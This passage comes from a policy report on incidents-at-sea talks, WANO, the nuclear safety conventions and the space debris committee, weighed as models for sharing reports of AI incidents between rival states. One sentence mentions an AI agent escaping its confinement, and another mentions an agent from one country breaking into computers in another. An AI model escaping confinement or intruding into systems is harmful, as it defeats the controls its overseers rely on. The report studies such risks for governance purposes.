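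The meetings continued after the Cold War, though less regularly. The Moscow Times describes a session at Naples in June 2015 as the navies' first since the Ukraine crisis began. NATO, by contrast, never resumed practical cooperation with Russia. The navies met again in Moscow in June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reports a session in Washington about the past year's aircraft intercepts and ship encounters. The next session was in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy (2021). It is unclear whether the navies have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

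### The US-China agreement of 1998

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the US and Chinese defence ministries concluded in January 1998, copied much from the US-Soviet model. The two sides would consult annually, take turns hosting, and keep the details confidential. The United States avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. The agreement also lacked the system that US and Soviet captains used to signal their intentions to each other. Pacific navies later developed a common code, which 21 of them reaffirmed at a meeting hosted by China in 2014. That November, the US and Chinese defence ministers signed rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks taken from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. Rules for aircraft followed ten months later.

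By 2015, the written rules were close to those of the Cold War, but they worked less well because the United States and China disagreed about where American forces could operate. A coastal state has economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and China claims that it may also restrict foreign military activity there. The United States denies this. It wants both crews to follow the rules when they meet, while China would prefer that American ships stay out of these waters. Pedrozo, who worked on the American side when the agreement was negotiated, says that China wanted an end to US surveillance in this zone and fewer large exercises. He opposes an Incidents at Sea agreement with China, while Winkler thinks one is worth pursuing, but both regard the disagreement over these waters as a basic obstacle.

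The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted their fleets to move freely, so their reviews seldom had to settle where warships could sail. The rules helped less when that question did arise. In February 1988, Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the Soviet Union said foreign warships needed its permission. The governments resolved the dispute through separate negotiations and a joint statement in September 1989.

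The US-China talks also left out many of the people causing the incidents. According to Pedrozo, most Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian oceanography and fisheries agencies, which did not answer to the defence ministry. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by the Chinese government tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS Impeccable and then stopped in its path. The two defence ministries had equal seats in the talks, but an agreement between them could not bind these crews.

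The forum could still discuss a serious accident. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The forum's talks did not help resolve the crisis, but they resumed that September with a special meeting in Guam, where the two militaries discussed the incident. They discussed it again in Beijing in December.

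### The cancellation of 2022 and an unanswered call

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recounts that China responded by suspending several military and law enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change. The Standard's *US, China hold military talks in Hawaii* (2024) confirms that the maritime talks were among the dialogues China ended. The range of subjects shows that China was not objecting to anything in the maritime talks themselves.

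The following year, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two militaries had set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In May 2022, by contrast, Austin had spoken for an hour with the Russian defence minister, although the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. Having a telephone line does not give the other side a reason to answer. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 faces the same problem.

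Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks. The maritime working group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, with 18 officials on each side, according to CNN (2024). It had last met online in December 2021, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. militaries meet in Hawaii to discuss maritime, air safety* (2024). Between the two meetings, the Pentagon accused Chinese warplanes of large numbers of risky encounters with US and allied surveillance aircraft (The Washington Times, 2024), but this is not evidence that the break in talks caused them. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command US forces in the Pacific, believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If so, a meeting of officers could have done little about it.

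### New START and its commission

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the two countries could check compliance through 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notifications of missile launches. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a technical body, dealt with problems in carrying out the treaty and normally met at least twice a year. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting*, the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted this regular dialogue, and the meetings stopped after 2021.

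The two governments agreed to meet in Cairo from 29 November 2022, partly to work out how to resume inspections, which had also stopped during the pandemic. Russia withdrew the day before. The American delegation had already arrived, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Rogers, Turner, Press Admin on Apparent Russian New START Treaty Violations*, a statement by Republican committee leaders. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, and insisted that this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". A week later he said that the meeting had "just been canceled" and that Russia would not propose new dates.

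The United States also used talks this way. It paused broader arms control talks after the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* reports that Washington then made resuming them conditional on the treaty's return to normal operation. Russia therefore had something to gain from attending in Cairo, but it still stayed away.

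In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped the required data exchanges, although both sides said they would keep to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty's original term had ended in 2021, and the single extension it allowed ran out on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. Six months later, Kommersant reported that Washington was still declining to discuss the matter.

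Some contact between the United States and Russia does not depend on New START. Each government runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, set up under a 1987 agreement, which exchanges notifications with its counterpart around the clock. A separate 1988 agreement requires each side to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance, so that legal duty did not expire with New START. It is less certain that both sides still fulfil it. On the day New START ended, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko called for the launch notices to continue, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, but he did not say what either government was doing.

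The same day, the United States and Russia agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level contact between their militaries, which had been suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). The two governments found it easier to agree on this contact than on letting inspectors count warheads.

### Possible explanations

| | Incidents at Sea reviews | US-China maritime talks | New START commission |
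|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the founding agreement | Navy chiefs, on behalf of their governments | Defence ministries | Presidents |
| Participants | Naval officers, with some diplomats | Military officers and officials | Treaty specialists |
| Subject | Conduct of ships and aircraft | The same, with a dispute over where US forces may operate | Inspections, data and compliance |
| Publicity | Very little during the Cold War | Private talks, but public accusations | Public dispute over the 2022 session |
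| Dependence on an expiring treaty | No | No | Yes |
| Known halts | 1985, for six months; none held from early 2014 to June 2015 | 2022 to 2024 | From 2021 |

The participants' rank explains little, since the naval reviews and the US-China talks were both meetings of military professionals. Winkler gives more weight to who signed the founding agreement. Warner signed for the US President and Gorshkov for the Soviet premier. The 1998 US-China agreement committed only the two defence ministries, and China's leaders could order theirs to stop. New START weakens this argument, because both presidents signed it and Russia still refused to attend meetings under it. A high-level signature may protect talks from a hostile ministry, but it does not stop national leaders who want to break them off.

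All three channels had a narrow agenda on paper, so breadth does not distinguish them either. It mattered more whether the two sides already agreed on the premise of the talks. The US and Soviet navies accepted each other's presence at sea, so they could discuss conduct there. The American and Chinese delegations could hardly discuss conduct without returning to whether US forces should be present at all.

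Privacy probably made the Soviet admiral's admission possible. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying today, when the United States publicises close approaches by Chinese fighters. But publicity may also result from the failure of private complaints, because a government that has given up on them has more reason to release the video. American and Soviet newspapers had also carried accusations about incidents at sea before 1972.

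A safety channel is at a disadvantage when the treaty behind it has an end date. The New START commission had no purpose apart from New START, so it lost its legal basis when the treaty expired, even though missiles remained a concern for both sides. The expiry explains why the commission could not be revived in its old form after February 2026, but not why it failed to meet in 2022, when the treaty had more than three years to run.

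### The price of cancelling

A government has an incentive to cancel a meeting when

S > V + C

A government deciding whether to cancel a meeting as a sign of anger weighs the value of that signal against what it would have gained from the meeting and any further penalty for staying away. Cifrino's advice in 1980 fits this closely. The United States had much to gain from the meeting because it needed to complain about the Harlan County. The penalty for staying away was also substantial, since a delay could have let the Soviet Union reopen the agreement. By refusing the entertainment, the Americans could send much of the same signal and still hold the meeting.

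In 2022, China gained a lot by cancelling several dialogues at once, because this showed the Chinese public and the US government how seriously it took Taiwan. The safety channels were probably worth little to China, since it wanted fewer American patrols more than it wanted safer ones. A risk of collision may even have helped China if it made the United States more cautious. China also risked little by cancelling, because it could expect the United States to accept a resumption later, as it did.

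If one side openly values a meeting more than the other does, the less interested side can hurt the other by cancelling and lose little itself. A senior US official, for example, called the 2024 talks "critical" to the safe operation of American forces. A government that wants a safety forum to last might therefore do better to keep quiet about its importance, although it also has to justify the forum to its own legislature.

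Small gestures can also disrupt talks. Cutting social events let the 1980 review go ahead, but a similar cut five years later led the Soviet delegation to withdraw. The Pentagon had publicized the second cut and linked it to a demand for an apology, which may have made it harder for Moscow to ignore. The navies resolved the dispute within six months because both still wanted the meetings. The meetings also raised the Soviet Navy's standing at home, which gave it a reason to protect them. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China partly because it would raise the standing of China's navy. That might also give the navy a reason to defend the talks the next time its government wanted to cancel a meeting.

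### Whether the talks lasted because little was at stake

A sceptic could say that the naval reviews lasted because they required neither side to give up anything important. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or its weapons. Weinel ordered his delegation to ignore secrets, and the Soviet Union lost no position at sea by promising not to shine lights at the bridges of American ships. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues from US records of the negotiations that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the underlying tension.

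The comparison with New START supports the sceptic. That treaty let each side inspect the other's nuclear bases and receive regular data on its forces. This information was worth far more to an enemy than a report of a near miss, and both the inspections and the data exchanges stopped. But the US-China maritime talks dealt with the same modest material as the naval reviews and broke down anyway. Low stakes may make talks easier to keep going, but they also mean that governments lose little by ending them.

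The agreement was meant to prevent collisions, and a navy that follows its rival at a safe distance has done that even if the rivalry is as bitter as before. Zhang's point about the form of confrontation is therefore also less damaging than it sounds. Lehman's examples show that both sides changed their conduct after hearing a complaint.

The harder objection is that the naval reviews covered incidents both sides had witnessed. A Soviet admiral who admitted a pilot's fault was explaining something the Americans had already seen, so the expected loss from leakage (q × L in the condition for sharing set out earlier) was very low. An AI failure inside a laboratory may have no foreign witness, and reporting it would reveal both the fault and the existence of the system that failed. The naval reviews are therefore a closer precedent for AI incidents that cross a border, such as an agent from one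 country breaking into computers in another, than for accidents that a government could keep secret.

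## Nuclear reactor safety after Chernobyl

Reactor faults are more like accidents inside an AI laboratory than collisions at sea are, because most reactor faults have no foreign witnesses. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced an accident only on 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

Governments responded to Chernobyl with treaties that oblige them to warn each other of accidents and to report on the safety of their reactors. The companies that run the reactors set up their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Russia, China and the United States are parties to the treaties, and their reactor operators belong to WANO.

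### An association of operators

Every organisation that operates a nuclear power plant is a member of WANO, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency also says that WANO "has no direct association with governments". But the Russian, Chinese and French states own their countries' main operators and could presumably order them to leave WANO.

WANO members belong to one or more of four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, depending on their location or a centre's expertise. WANO also has a head office in London and a support office in Shanghai. According to WANO's *Governance and Structure*, each centre has its own board and fills three seats on the main board. The chairperson, president and chief executive bring the main board's total to fifteen.

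Membership of the centres does not follow political alliances. An Armenian, a Chinese and a Russian manager hold Moscow's three seats, and another Chinese company has one of Tokyo's. China General Nuclear, one of the largest Chinese operators, belongs to the Paris centre, as does France's EDF. WANO (2024) reports that the association also helped members start new reactors in two rival states, India and Pakistan, in 2021.

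### From an event to a report

Suppose a backup pump fails during a routine test. The operator works out why and reports the event to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose analysts screen it alongside reports and performance data from other plants. Members can then read about the event in an archive on WANO's members-only website.

If the event is significant, WANO may write a longer analysis called a Significant Event Report. This report is advisory, but other plants are expected to study its lessons and act on those that apply to them. A Significant Operating Experience Report covers the main causes of significant events, or a trend across several, and members are expected to carry out its recommendations. According to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, review teams later check how well each plant has done so.

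Members must host these peer reviews, which take place every four years with a follow-up after two (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). An international team of WANO staff and people from other operators visits the plant and looks for weaknesses. When the Moscow centre reviewed Russia's floating nuclear plant in the Arctic port of Pevek, it sent 13 international experts for two weeks, according to Atom Media's *The World's Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant*, a Russian nuclear industry press release. Between visits, WANO tracks performance data and sends plants quarterly reports so that it can spot a decline before the next review.

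The team reports the weaknesses it finds to the operator's senior management, while WANO shares the plant's strengths and good practices with other members. An operator can therefore admit a foreign team without telling the whole industry what is wrong with its plant, although it is still expected to report events.

A WANO representative defended this secrecy in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He said confidentiality lets reviewers be "far more aggressive and forthright in what we write", whereas the IAEA has to publish what its review missions find. He added that chief executives learn at WANO's general meetings how the industry is performing, which puts pressure on the weaker performers. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the organisation whose work the secrecy protects, and outsiders cannot compare WANO's confidential reports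 with the IAEA's published ones.

Frank criticism is also of limited use if the operator does not know how to respond. WANO (2017) acknowledged that members accepted the diagnoses in its reviews but sometimes found the solutions less clear. Membership did not prevent the 2011 accident at Fukushima, even though all operators, including Fukushima's, belonged to the association. At one time, WANO aimed to review each reactor only once every six years.

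### The Moscow centre after 2022

In Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government of one WANO member attacked another member's plants. The Ukrainian operator Energoatom had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion began, it announced that its four plants, with 15 reactors, had moved to the Paris centre, as Interfax (2022) reported. The closed Chornobyl plant, a separate member, received approval for the same move on 6 July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

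The war was only part of the reason for Energoatom's move. In October 2019 the company had agreed that Paris would conduct all its peer reviews from 2022, and World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reports that the chairman of the Moscow centre also signed the agreement. The two centres had already reviewed Ukraine's Rivne plant together in 2017. The invasion probably made a complete break with Moscow urgent, but the association already had a way to arrange one.

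The transfer included the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian troops had occupied in early March. WANO could change the plant's affiliation through Energoatom, but a review team would still need the occupying forces' permission to enter.

Russia's operator stayed in WANO, and the Moscow centre kept working. Staff from the London office attended the centre's general meeting in Armenia in April 2023, according to Armenian NPP's *WANO MC General Meeting and Governing Board Meeting in Armenia* (2023). The centre's chairman took part in the main board's meeting in Budapest in October 2025. In April 2026 the centre hosted a meeting on repair documents at Russia's Novovoronezh plant. Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026) lists participants from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, but none from Western plants, so the exchange may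 have narrowed even though the association is intact. Event reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russian plants still send as many as before.

Governments, by contrast, suspended Russia from their own forum, the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had admitted it in 2013. The OECD's ruling body decided on the suspension on 11 April 2022, with effect a month later, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*.

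Part of the difference is that ministers have to answer to voters for sitting with an aggressor, while power company managers rarely do. WANO's structure also helped, because Energoatom could stop dealing with Moscow without leaving the association or persuading the other members to expel Russia. The allies in the NATO-Russia Council had no equivalent way to leave without stopping the meeting.

Members could accept the consequences of this choice only because knowledge of Soviet-designed reactors, which Energoatom runs, also existed outside Russia. WANO's *Paris Centre* lists Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and Finnish operators that run reactors of the same family. It also shows that the centre's staff grew from 40 in 2010 to 157 in December 2025, mainly to meet demand for more frequent reviews and for help with emergency preparedness.

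### What states owe each other

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. A state must immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect, and give the accident's time, exact location and nature. The duty applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in amounts that matter for another state's safety, so an accident that stays inside the plant does not trigger it.

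A state needs no other member's approval to report an accident, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report one. But Chernobyl showed that a neighbour's instruments would detect a large release within days. A government that hides such an accident gains little time and loses credibility, so states already have good reason to do what the convention requires.

Countries report smaller faults to an Incident Reporting System that the IAEA runs with the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). They submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System* (2021). With roughly 450 reactors in operation worldwide, that is about one report a year for every five or six reactors. At meetings in 2018, experts sorted the events into categories, looked for trends and drafted the lessons for publication.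 The number of reports is modest, but countries are sharing actual incidents and not only agreeing on definitions.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers the safety of civilian nuclear plants. Its parties meet at least every three years. Before each meeting, every party submits a report on how it is fulfilling its obligations, and the others read it and send written questions. At the meeting, the parties discuss the reports in small groups. The debates are confidential, but the parties adopt by consensus a public summary of the issues and conclusions. One state can therefore block the summary, but it cannot withdraw another state's report or stop a third state from asking about it.

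| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | What they must decide together |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANO | Operators | Event reports, performance data, peer reviews | General policy, through the board |
| Early notification convention | States | Warnings of accidents that may cross a border | Nothing before a warning |
| Incident Reporting System | States | Reports of incidents at plants | Nothing before a report |
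| Convention on Nuclear Safety | States | National reports, written questions and answers | The public summary, and any amendment |

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, presents the IAEA as a model for AI, crediting it with combining "rigorous inspections" and technical assistance. However, the treaty it cites for inspections is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors check whether a state is diverting nuclear material, not whether its reactors are safe. The nuclear safety conventions rely on governments to describe their own plants and on other governments to ask good questions. An AI body built on those conventions would have far weaker powers than "rigorous inspections" suggests.

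### The Swiss amendment

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. Governments would also have had to apply these aims to existing plants when choosing safety improvements. This could have been expensive for countries with many old reactors, and the United States, which had the most, opposed the amendment.

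The parties sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference in Vienna in February 2015. They could not reach consensus on it and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. The declaration kept much of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing ones, it called for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements.

The convention lets a conference adopt an amendment with the support of two-thirds of all parties if consensus fails. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so outvoting the United States would not have obliged it to change any of its reactors. A looser rule than consensus would have allowed Switzerland's text to be adopted without the consent of the states whose old reactors it partly concerned.

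The parties kept exchanging reports and questions after the amendment failed. In the declaration, they also agreed to cover the new principles in their national reports, starting with those for the 2017 review meeting. A government that had refused a legal duty to improve its old plants now had to explain to the others what it was doing about them. The need for consensus weakened the collective decision, but it did not reduce disclosure and probably increased it slightly.

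### Helping a rival secure its weapons

Information about reactor safety is easier to share than information about nuclear weapons safety, which may also reveal how the sender's own weapons work. The United States nevertheless described early permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this and later American transfers and argues that the complexity of the technology mattered a great deal. Soviet engineers could develop their own early locks once they understood the idea. More advanced safeguards are integrated into the weapon's design, and a written description is not enough to reproduce them. Sharing them requires long practical contact between specialists who trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists developed such contact in the 1990s, while the United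 States declined to give China comparable help with its locks.

Better political relations could instead explain both the contact and the transfers, since governments allow their weapons scientists to meet when relations are already improving. The early locks are a counterexample, because the United States shared them during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. With so few cases, it is hard to say how much the specialists' ties contributed by themselves.

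RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. American and Chinese nuclear experts have a record of such contact, though it began on unequal terms. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all of them. The expected return to the United States (R in the condition for sharing set out earlier) was then small, so to justify sharing it had to value Chinese safety for its own sake.

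The United States and China opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit organisation in Washington, strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security. NTI held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese partners at the centre in July 2026, one of several since 2018. Such meetings keep specialists in touch, but the participants cannot commit their governments to share anything.

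For AI, RAND suggests that the United States may be safer if it avoids technical cooperation with China and instead discusses risk management protocols or incident reporting. But Thurnherr lists detailed reports of serious incidents among the material that needs the most protection. The two positions are compatible only if the reports leave out details such as attack code, as State A's summary did in the earlier example.

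### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity to the grid their plants are connected to, so a Russian plant loses no customers when a French one runs better. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar services to the same customers around the world, and a lesson that saves a competitor months of failed work is commercially valuable. Nuclear companies also have some commercial rivalry, as Russia's state company Rosatom competes to build reactors abroad, but reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) cover how plants are run, not bids to build them.

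An accident at one plant also damages the whole industry. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Every operator therefore has a large stake in how safely the worst operator runs its plants, even if the worst operator never sends back a useful report. A disaster caused by an AI system might have the same effect on AI developers, but an ordinary failure at one AI company is more likely to send its customers to another.

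Another problem is that AI safety methods can have military value. A lesson about a faulty reactor valve seldom improves a weapon, but a method that makes an AI system safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This improves both the model's behaviour and its performance.

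Nuclear bodies have also made their task easier by excluding security. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, a guide to learning from events, does not cover experience with security, mainly because some of that information may be confidential. A nuclear plant can report a broken pump separately from a gap in its perimeter fence. In AI, the same flaw is often both a safety and a security problem, because a weakness that lets an agent escape its confinement may also let an intruder in. An AI forum that excluded security would lose some of its most useful reports.

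Giving companies seats could still help in AI. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers, and to some extent companies, kept working together while their governments cooperated very little. But their evidence concerns joint papers and business ventures, and publishing a success with a foreign colleague is much easier than describing a failure to a competitor. An AI developer would also have more to fear from a visiting review team than a reactor operator does, because the reviewers might learn how the developer's next model works by watching its staff work. A review every four years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but it would miss entire generations of AI models.

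## Space debris and the Arctic: two technical forums run by consensus

The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) and the Arctic Council both include Russia and the United States. Like the NATO-Russia Council, which has not met since January 2022, they give members equal seats and decide by consensus. If those two features make a forum break down, the IADC and the Arctic Council should also have broken down in similar crises. The IADC kept meeting after China destroyed a satellite in 2007 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Arctic Council stopped work a week after the invasion and resumed part of it over the next two years.

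### Thirteen space agencies

Space debris consists of dead satellites, rocket stages and fragments in orbit, any of which can destroy a working satellite, whoever owns it. The American, Russian and European space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) with Japan in 1993 to exchange research on debris. China's agency had joined by 1997. The committee now has 13 members and three associates, according to the UK Space Agency (2026), which chaired it until April of that year.

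The IADC's *Terms of Reference for the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee* (1997) gives every member a seat on a Steering Group. Four expert working groups cover measurement, debris modeling, spacecraft shielding, and mitigation (creating less debris). Members must join the mitigation group and may skip the others. Agencies can bring people from elsewhere in government. In 1997 a Russian chaired the measurement group, and the mitigation group's deputy chair worked at a US Air Force laboratory. Companies have no seats. A British official told a UN space committee in 2026 that this keeps the work impartial, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

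The IADC's 1997 terms require a unanimous decision to admit a member and mutual agreement to change the terms, but they contain no general decision rule. Soucek and Krag (2016) describe consensus as the committee's practice for technical recommendations and add that the IADC has no legal personality. The committee also has no power to demand data. The terms call for members to exchange data "as appropriate" but expressly create no obligation to do so. Any member may terminate the arrangement with three months' written notice, which presumably ends only that member's participation.

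The founders wanted a committee of "manageable size" and restricted membership to bodies that run space programmes and research debris. When many more agencies asked to join, the members created an observer status, according to the think tank ESPI (2024). They later added associate membership, which Australia and Spain took up in 2025 (UK Space Agency, *New members join space debris committee*, 2025). Both categories let more agencies take part without adding to the 13 full members.

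### Guidelines and joint exercises

The committee's best-known decision is its set of guidelines for limiting debris. The mitigation group began work on them in October 1999, and the Steering Group adopted the text by consensus three years later, according to *Space Debris Mitigation Standards*, a compendium from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. The guidelines ask operators to prevent explosions and collisions in orbit, to remove spacecraft from crowded orbits at the end of their working lives, and to release fewer objects during normal operations. The IADC cannot enforce them, but they became the basis for UN guidelines, and many national regulators have built them into their licensing rules.

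Consensus shaped the text of the guidelines, under which a spacecraft in low orbit should come down as soon as practicable, and within 25 years at most. Alessandro Rossi, an Italian debris researcher, calls this limit a "pragmatic engineering threshold" in *Space debris modelling and IADC lessons learned*, a talk giving his personal views. Researchers ran long simulations of the debris population, then compromised between a cleaner orbit and the fuel that operators would have to carry. In one set of simulations, bringing a spacecraft down at once required on average about 24 per cent more change in speed than letting it descend over 25 years. The members have revised the guidelines four times and kept the 25-year maximum.

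The committee also asks its members to share live data. At least once a year, they practise predicting when and where a large object will fall to Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs a website on which members post the object's orbit, their observations and their predictions. Members completed 27 of these campaigns between 1998 and early 2023, according to *Annual Report 2022*, which Krag (2023) presented to a UN committee on the IADC's behalf.

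One campaign tracked Tiangong-1, an uncrewed Chinese space station that fell in 2018. ESA (2017) lists NASA, Roscosmos (the Russian agency) and China's space agency among the committee's members at the time. ESA reported that all members agreed to the choice of target, so China accepted that its rivals would study its station's fall. Participants pooled their radar and other tracking data and checked each other's predictions. A member can test its methods this way by comparing its predictions with the object's actual fall. It does not have to reveal everything its sensors can see, because it chooses which observations of that one object to post.

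### The Beijing meeting of 2007

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, about 860 kilometres above the Earth. The strike created thousands of fragments that will threaten other satellites for decades, perhaps centuries. China then called off the IADC's annual meeting, which was due to take place in Beijing that April.

*China meeting on space waste delayed* (2007) cites a Financial Times report that China may have feared the meeting would become a platform for criticism. Some participants told the newspaper that the meeting might also have shown how little China's debris experts had known about the effects of the test. The newspaper expected the meeting in November, but France hosted it in Toulouse in July, and China sent a full delegation, as *China Says Work Under Way to Mitigate Space Junk* confirms.

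SpaceNews reconstructed the Toulouse meeting from interviews with delegates. All 11 agencies then in the IADC attended. In the full session, the Chinese delegation excused itself for the cancellation and did not mention the missile test. In a smaller session for heads of delegation, Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, bluntly described the size of the debris field and how long it would last. The Chinese delegation protested that the IADC was no place to discuss members' political strategy and asked to keep to technical matters, but the consensus rule gave it no way to stop Johnson from speaking.

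Russia was more forthcoming about a failure of its own at the same meeting, and gave the United States, China and others an incident report. The upper stage of a Russian rocket had broken up in February, a year after it failed and left a satellite in a useless orbit. Russian officials explained that the original failure had also disabled the command to empty the stage's fuel tanks, a standard precaution against explosions. They promised to work on backup controls.

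Both countries had an equal seat and a veto, so seating and decision rules do not explain the difference. Russia was explaining an accident in a civilian launch, while China would have had to explain a weapon test. The Chinese delegates may also have had little to tell, since officials at the meeting said the delegates clearly had little influence over China's military. A forum of civilian agencies can obtain only what those agencies know, and the same would be true of an AI forum that seated testing institutes but no defence ministries.

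The United States reacted more strongly in its direct dealings with China. Within weeks of the test, it suspended plans for joint space ventures, including exploration of the Moon (The Washington Times, 2007). Those plans had not gone beyond initial discussions, so they were easy to drop. Still, NASA's debris experts met their Chinese counterparts in Toulouse five months later.

### The committee since 2022

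The IADC scheduled its 2022 meeting for October on the South Korean island of Jeju (IADC meeting website, 2022), and South Korea's agency hosted it, according to Krag's report. The committee met in Germany the following year. In April 2024, 94 delegates met in Bengaluru, India (King, 2024, *42nd Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC)*). More than 100 attended the closed sessions at Harwell, England, in April 2026.

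It is less clear who came. ESA's *IADC celebrates 30th anniversary at ESOC* lists both the Russian and the Ukrainian space agency as members in 2023. The committee still had 13 members in 2026, so both had probably stayed. But the British accounts of the Bengaluru and Harwell meetings give only total numbers, so they don't show whether either agency attended. It is also unknown whether Russian experts still contribute as much as they did in Toulouse. Rossi thinks that political changes have made the committee's work harder and more important.

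Its members were willing to study awkward subjects. In November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos-1408, an old Soviet satellite, with a missile. The measurement group analysed this "intentional fragmentation", and Krag reported the work openly to the UN. China had objected in 2007 that a blunt assessment of its own anti-satellite test was political, but a technical group could study the Russian fragments without asking why Russia had fired the missile.

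The committee also continued its joint exercises. In a 2022 campaign, its members tracked an American Starlink satellite, which re-entered the atmosphere in October, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### NASA's limits on contact with China

The United States treats bilateral meetings with China very differently from multilateral ones. Since 2011, a provision in annual US spending laws known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral activities with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless Congress authorises them or NASA first certifies that they carry no risk of leaking sensitive technology.

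NASA staff at first read the ban too broadly, and in 2013 they turned away Chinese researchers from an astronomy conference at a NASA centre in California. Wolf himself objected, writing to the agency that the law restricted bilateral meetings, not multilateral ones. NASA's experts can therefore meet Chinese officials in the IADC, though they could not freely arrange a bilateral meeting on the same subjects.

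The ban still allows some direct exchanges on safety. In 2021 NASA and China's space agency exchanged orbital data to lower the risk of a collision between their spacecraft around Mars. But a bilateral exchange needs special permission, which takes time and exposes officials to criticism in Congress. Disclosure can therefore be easier in a multilateral forum, even with more recipients, although the earlier example of 29 members suggests the opposite. This advantage depends on the wording of one country's law, and the legislature could extend the ban to multilateral exchanges.

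China's term as IADC chair, which began at the end of the Harwell meeting, is a new test of the arrangement. The chair hosts the annual session, so China is due to host the next one, twenty years after it cancelled the meeting in Beijing.

### The pause in the Arctic Council

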